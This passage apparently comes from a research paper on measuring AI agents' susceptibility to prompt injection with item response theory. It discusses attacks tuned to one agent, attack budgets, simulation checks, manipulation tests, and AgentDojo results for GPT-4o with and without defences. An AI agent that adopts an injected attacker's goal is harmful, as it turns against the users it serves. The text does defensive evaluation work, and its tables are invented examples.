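An IRT model gives each attack a single strength that applies to every agent. Real attackers can study a particular agent, test an attack on it and revise the attack until it works. An attack developed this way may be very strong against its target but weak against all other agents. The table shows an invented example in which each attacker has tuned an attack to one of two agents.

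| Chance of adoption | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tuned to A | 88% | 27% |
| Attack tuned to B | 27% | 88% |

No set of agent susceptibilities and attack strengths fits these results. A Rasch model would estimate that the agents are equally susceptible and the attacks equally strong, so it would predict a 57% chance of adoption in every cell. An attacker who knows the target would choose the matching attack and succeed much more often than that.

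The problem is worse if researchers try each tuned attack only on the agent it was tuned against. A high success rate could then mean that the agent is susceptible or that the attack is unusually strong. Researchers cannot tell which from the data, because no two agents face the same attack.

The objection also applies to the idea of a single level of resistance. An IRT estimate summarises how an agent responds to a collection of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. An agent may resist 999 attacks out of 1,000 and still be unsafe if anyone can find and reuse the one that succeeds. The collection also goes out of date, because developers train new models to resist known attacks. A new model may then appear generally resistant when it has only learned to recognise the attacks in the test.

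Wording can cause a milder version of the problem even when nobody is adapting. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems respond systematically to changes in phrasing, while IRT treats this variation as random noise. If each question has only one phrasing, the effect of that phrasing can be mistaken for the question's difficulty or the model's ability. Testing several wordings of each attack would help separate these effects.

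The best reply to the objection is to treat the whole attack procedure as the item. Researchers would give every agent the same attacker, such as a search program that may make 100 attempts, see the agent's replies and spend a fixed amount of money. The attack texts would differ between agents, but all would come from the same method and budget. Chouldechova and colleagues' framework supports this approach because it includes the attacker's constraints, resources and information in the definition of what an ASR measures. The estimated attack strength would then describe that search program with that budget.

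For the procedure to be informative about susceptibility, researchers also have to control what feedback the search program gets. If the program is told only whether the attacker's goal was completed, it will get little useful feedback from an incompetent agent and may never find the best attack, so the agent's incompetence would weaken the attack. Feedback on whether the agent adopted the goal would reduce this problem. After the search, researchers should rerun the chosen attack in new sessions, since it may have worked the first time by luck.

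Stating the attack method and budget makes fair comparisons possible, but only for that method and budget. Suppose attackers succeed against agent E in 5% of cases after one attempt and 60% after 100, and against agent F in 15% and 20%. E is safer against an attacker who tries once, but F is safer against one who tries 100 times. A single susceptibility estimate cannot capture this difference, so researchers would need to test several budgets. Even then, a new attack method could change the ranking.

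### Simulated recovery and held-out prediction

Researchers can test some of these assumptions before relying on the estimates. In simulated recovery, they choose values for competence, susceptibility and attack strength, use the model to generate artificial results, and check whether the fitting procedure recovers those values. The simulation should have the same number of agents and the same missing cells as the real data.

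If the method cannot recover known values from simulated data, its estimates for real agents are not credible. Successful recovery shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true, and they may be false for real agents. Kang makes this point about simulations generated from a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, which do not prove that real benchmarks follow that model. A tougher test would add related agents, judge errors and attacks that work unusually well on one agent to the simulation, then measure how far the estimates move.

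Simulation also shows what to expect by chance. In Sharma and colleagues' study, subject areas explained 3.5% of the main variation in the real answers. This is little evidence for separate abilities, because simulations with a single ability produced 3.1% on average.

Another check is to hide some results and predict them from the rest. Predicting scattered results is fairly easy because the remaining data include the same agents and attacks. Hiding all the results for a developer, attack method or domain is a better test of whether the estimates apply to something new. Researchers can also compare estimates from different groups of agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with two halves of their sample and found that many items that seemed revealing in one half were much less so in the other.

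Good predictions do not prove that the traits are correctly separated, since a one-trait model may predict just as well. Researchers therefore need cases where the competing models make different predictions. For example, they could fit the models to ordinary runs and then predict what happens when agents start at the planted text. A weak agent's ASR should stay low if the agent is resistant, but rise if it had only failed to find the text.

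### Changing one trait at a time

The most direct check would be a manipulation test, in which researchers deliberately change one trait and see which estimate moves. Making an agent's tools less reliable should lower its competence but leave its susceptibility alone. Adding a defence should mainly lower its susceptibility. This invented example starts with the strong agent used earlier to explain the three steps of an attack:

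| | Exposed | Adopts, given exposure | Completes, given adoption | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 17.1% |
| With unreliable tools | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 8.4% |
| With a defence | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8.6% |

Making the tools unreliable and adding a defence both cut the attack success rate (ASR) in half, so the ASR alone cannot show which change the researchers made. A model that separates the two traits properly should attribute the fall from unreliable tools to lower competence and the fall from the defence to lower susceptibility. The agent's success in runs without attacks should also fall with unreliable tools but hardly change with the defence.

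Replacing the model with a smaller one would be a poor way to reduce competence, because the smaller model may also respond differently to hostile instructions. Random tool failures are better, but an agent with broken tools might become more willing to follow any instructions it finds. The susceptibility estimate would then change because the agent's behaviour had changed, not because of an estimation error. Some defences also reduce competence, as one of the guards in the CT0 tests did, so both estimates should change when such a defence is added.

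This test compares each agent with itself, so it does not require hundreds of unrelated models, but it does require many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in adoption from 20% to 10% takes about 200 exposed runs in each condition. Showing that weaker tools have not changed a 20% adoption rate by more than five percentage points takes roughly 1,100 in each condition. These figures assume independent runs, so reusing the same tasks would increase the number needed.

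In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a test for other traits. They studied propensities, meaning tendencies such as risk aversion or a willingness to answer without enough knowledge. Their model gives each question an ideal range for a tendency, since too much or too little can lead to a wrong answer. They used easy questions to limit the effect of ability, and gave 12 language models instructions that pushed each of four tendencies to seven levels.

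The estimated tendency usually followed the instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of 48 combinations of model and tendency. It did so much less often for introversion, where only 4 of the 12 models reached that level. Adding propensities to capabilities also improved predictions on unseen benchmarks, but raised the AUC by only 0.019. The correlations show that an estimate can respond to a deliberate change in a tendency. A full manipulation test would also check that the estimated capabilities stayed the same, and would then change capability while keeping the tendency fixed.

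The five GPT-4o rows in the AgentDojo table could be a starting point for agents, because they use the same model and differ only in the defence. GPT-4o's average score is 44.5% without a defence. It rises to about 51% when the software marks tool outputs with special symbols or repeats the user's request, but falls to 35.2% with a filter on the available tools and 17.0% with an attack detector. The averages do not show whether the detector made the agent fail tasks without an attack or affected only the attacked runs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers need item-by-item results to diagnose such problems. They would also need to know which runs contained an attack, whether the agent read the attack, and whether it then adopted the attacker's goal.
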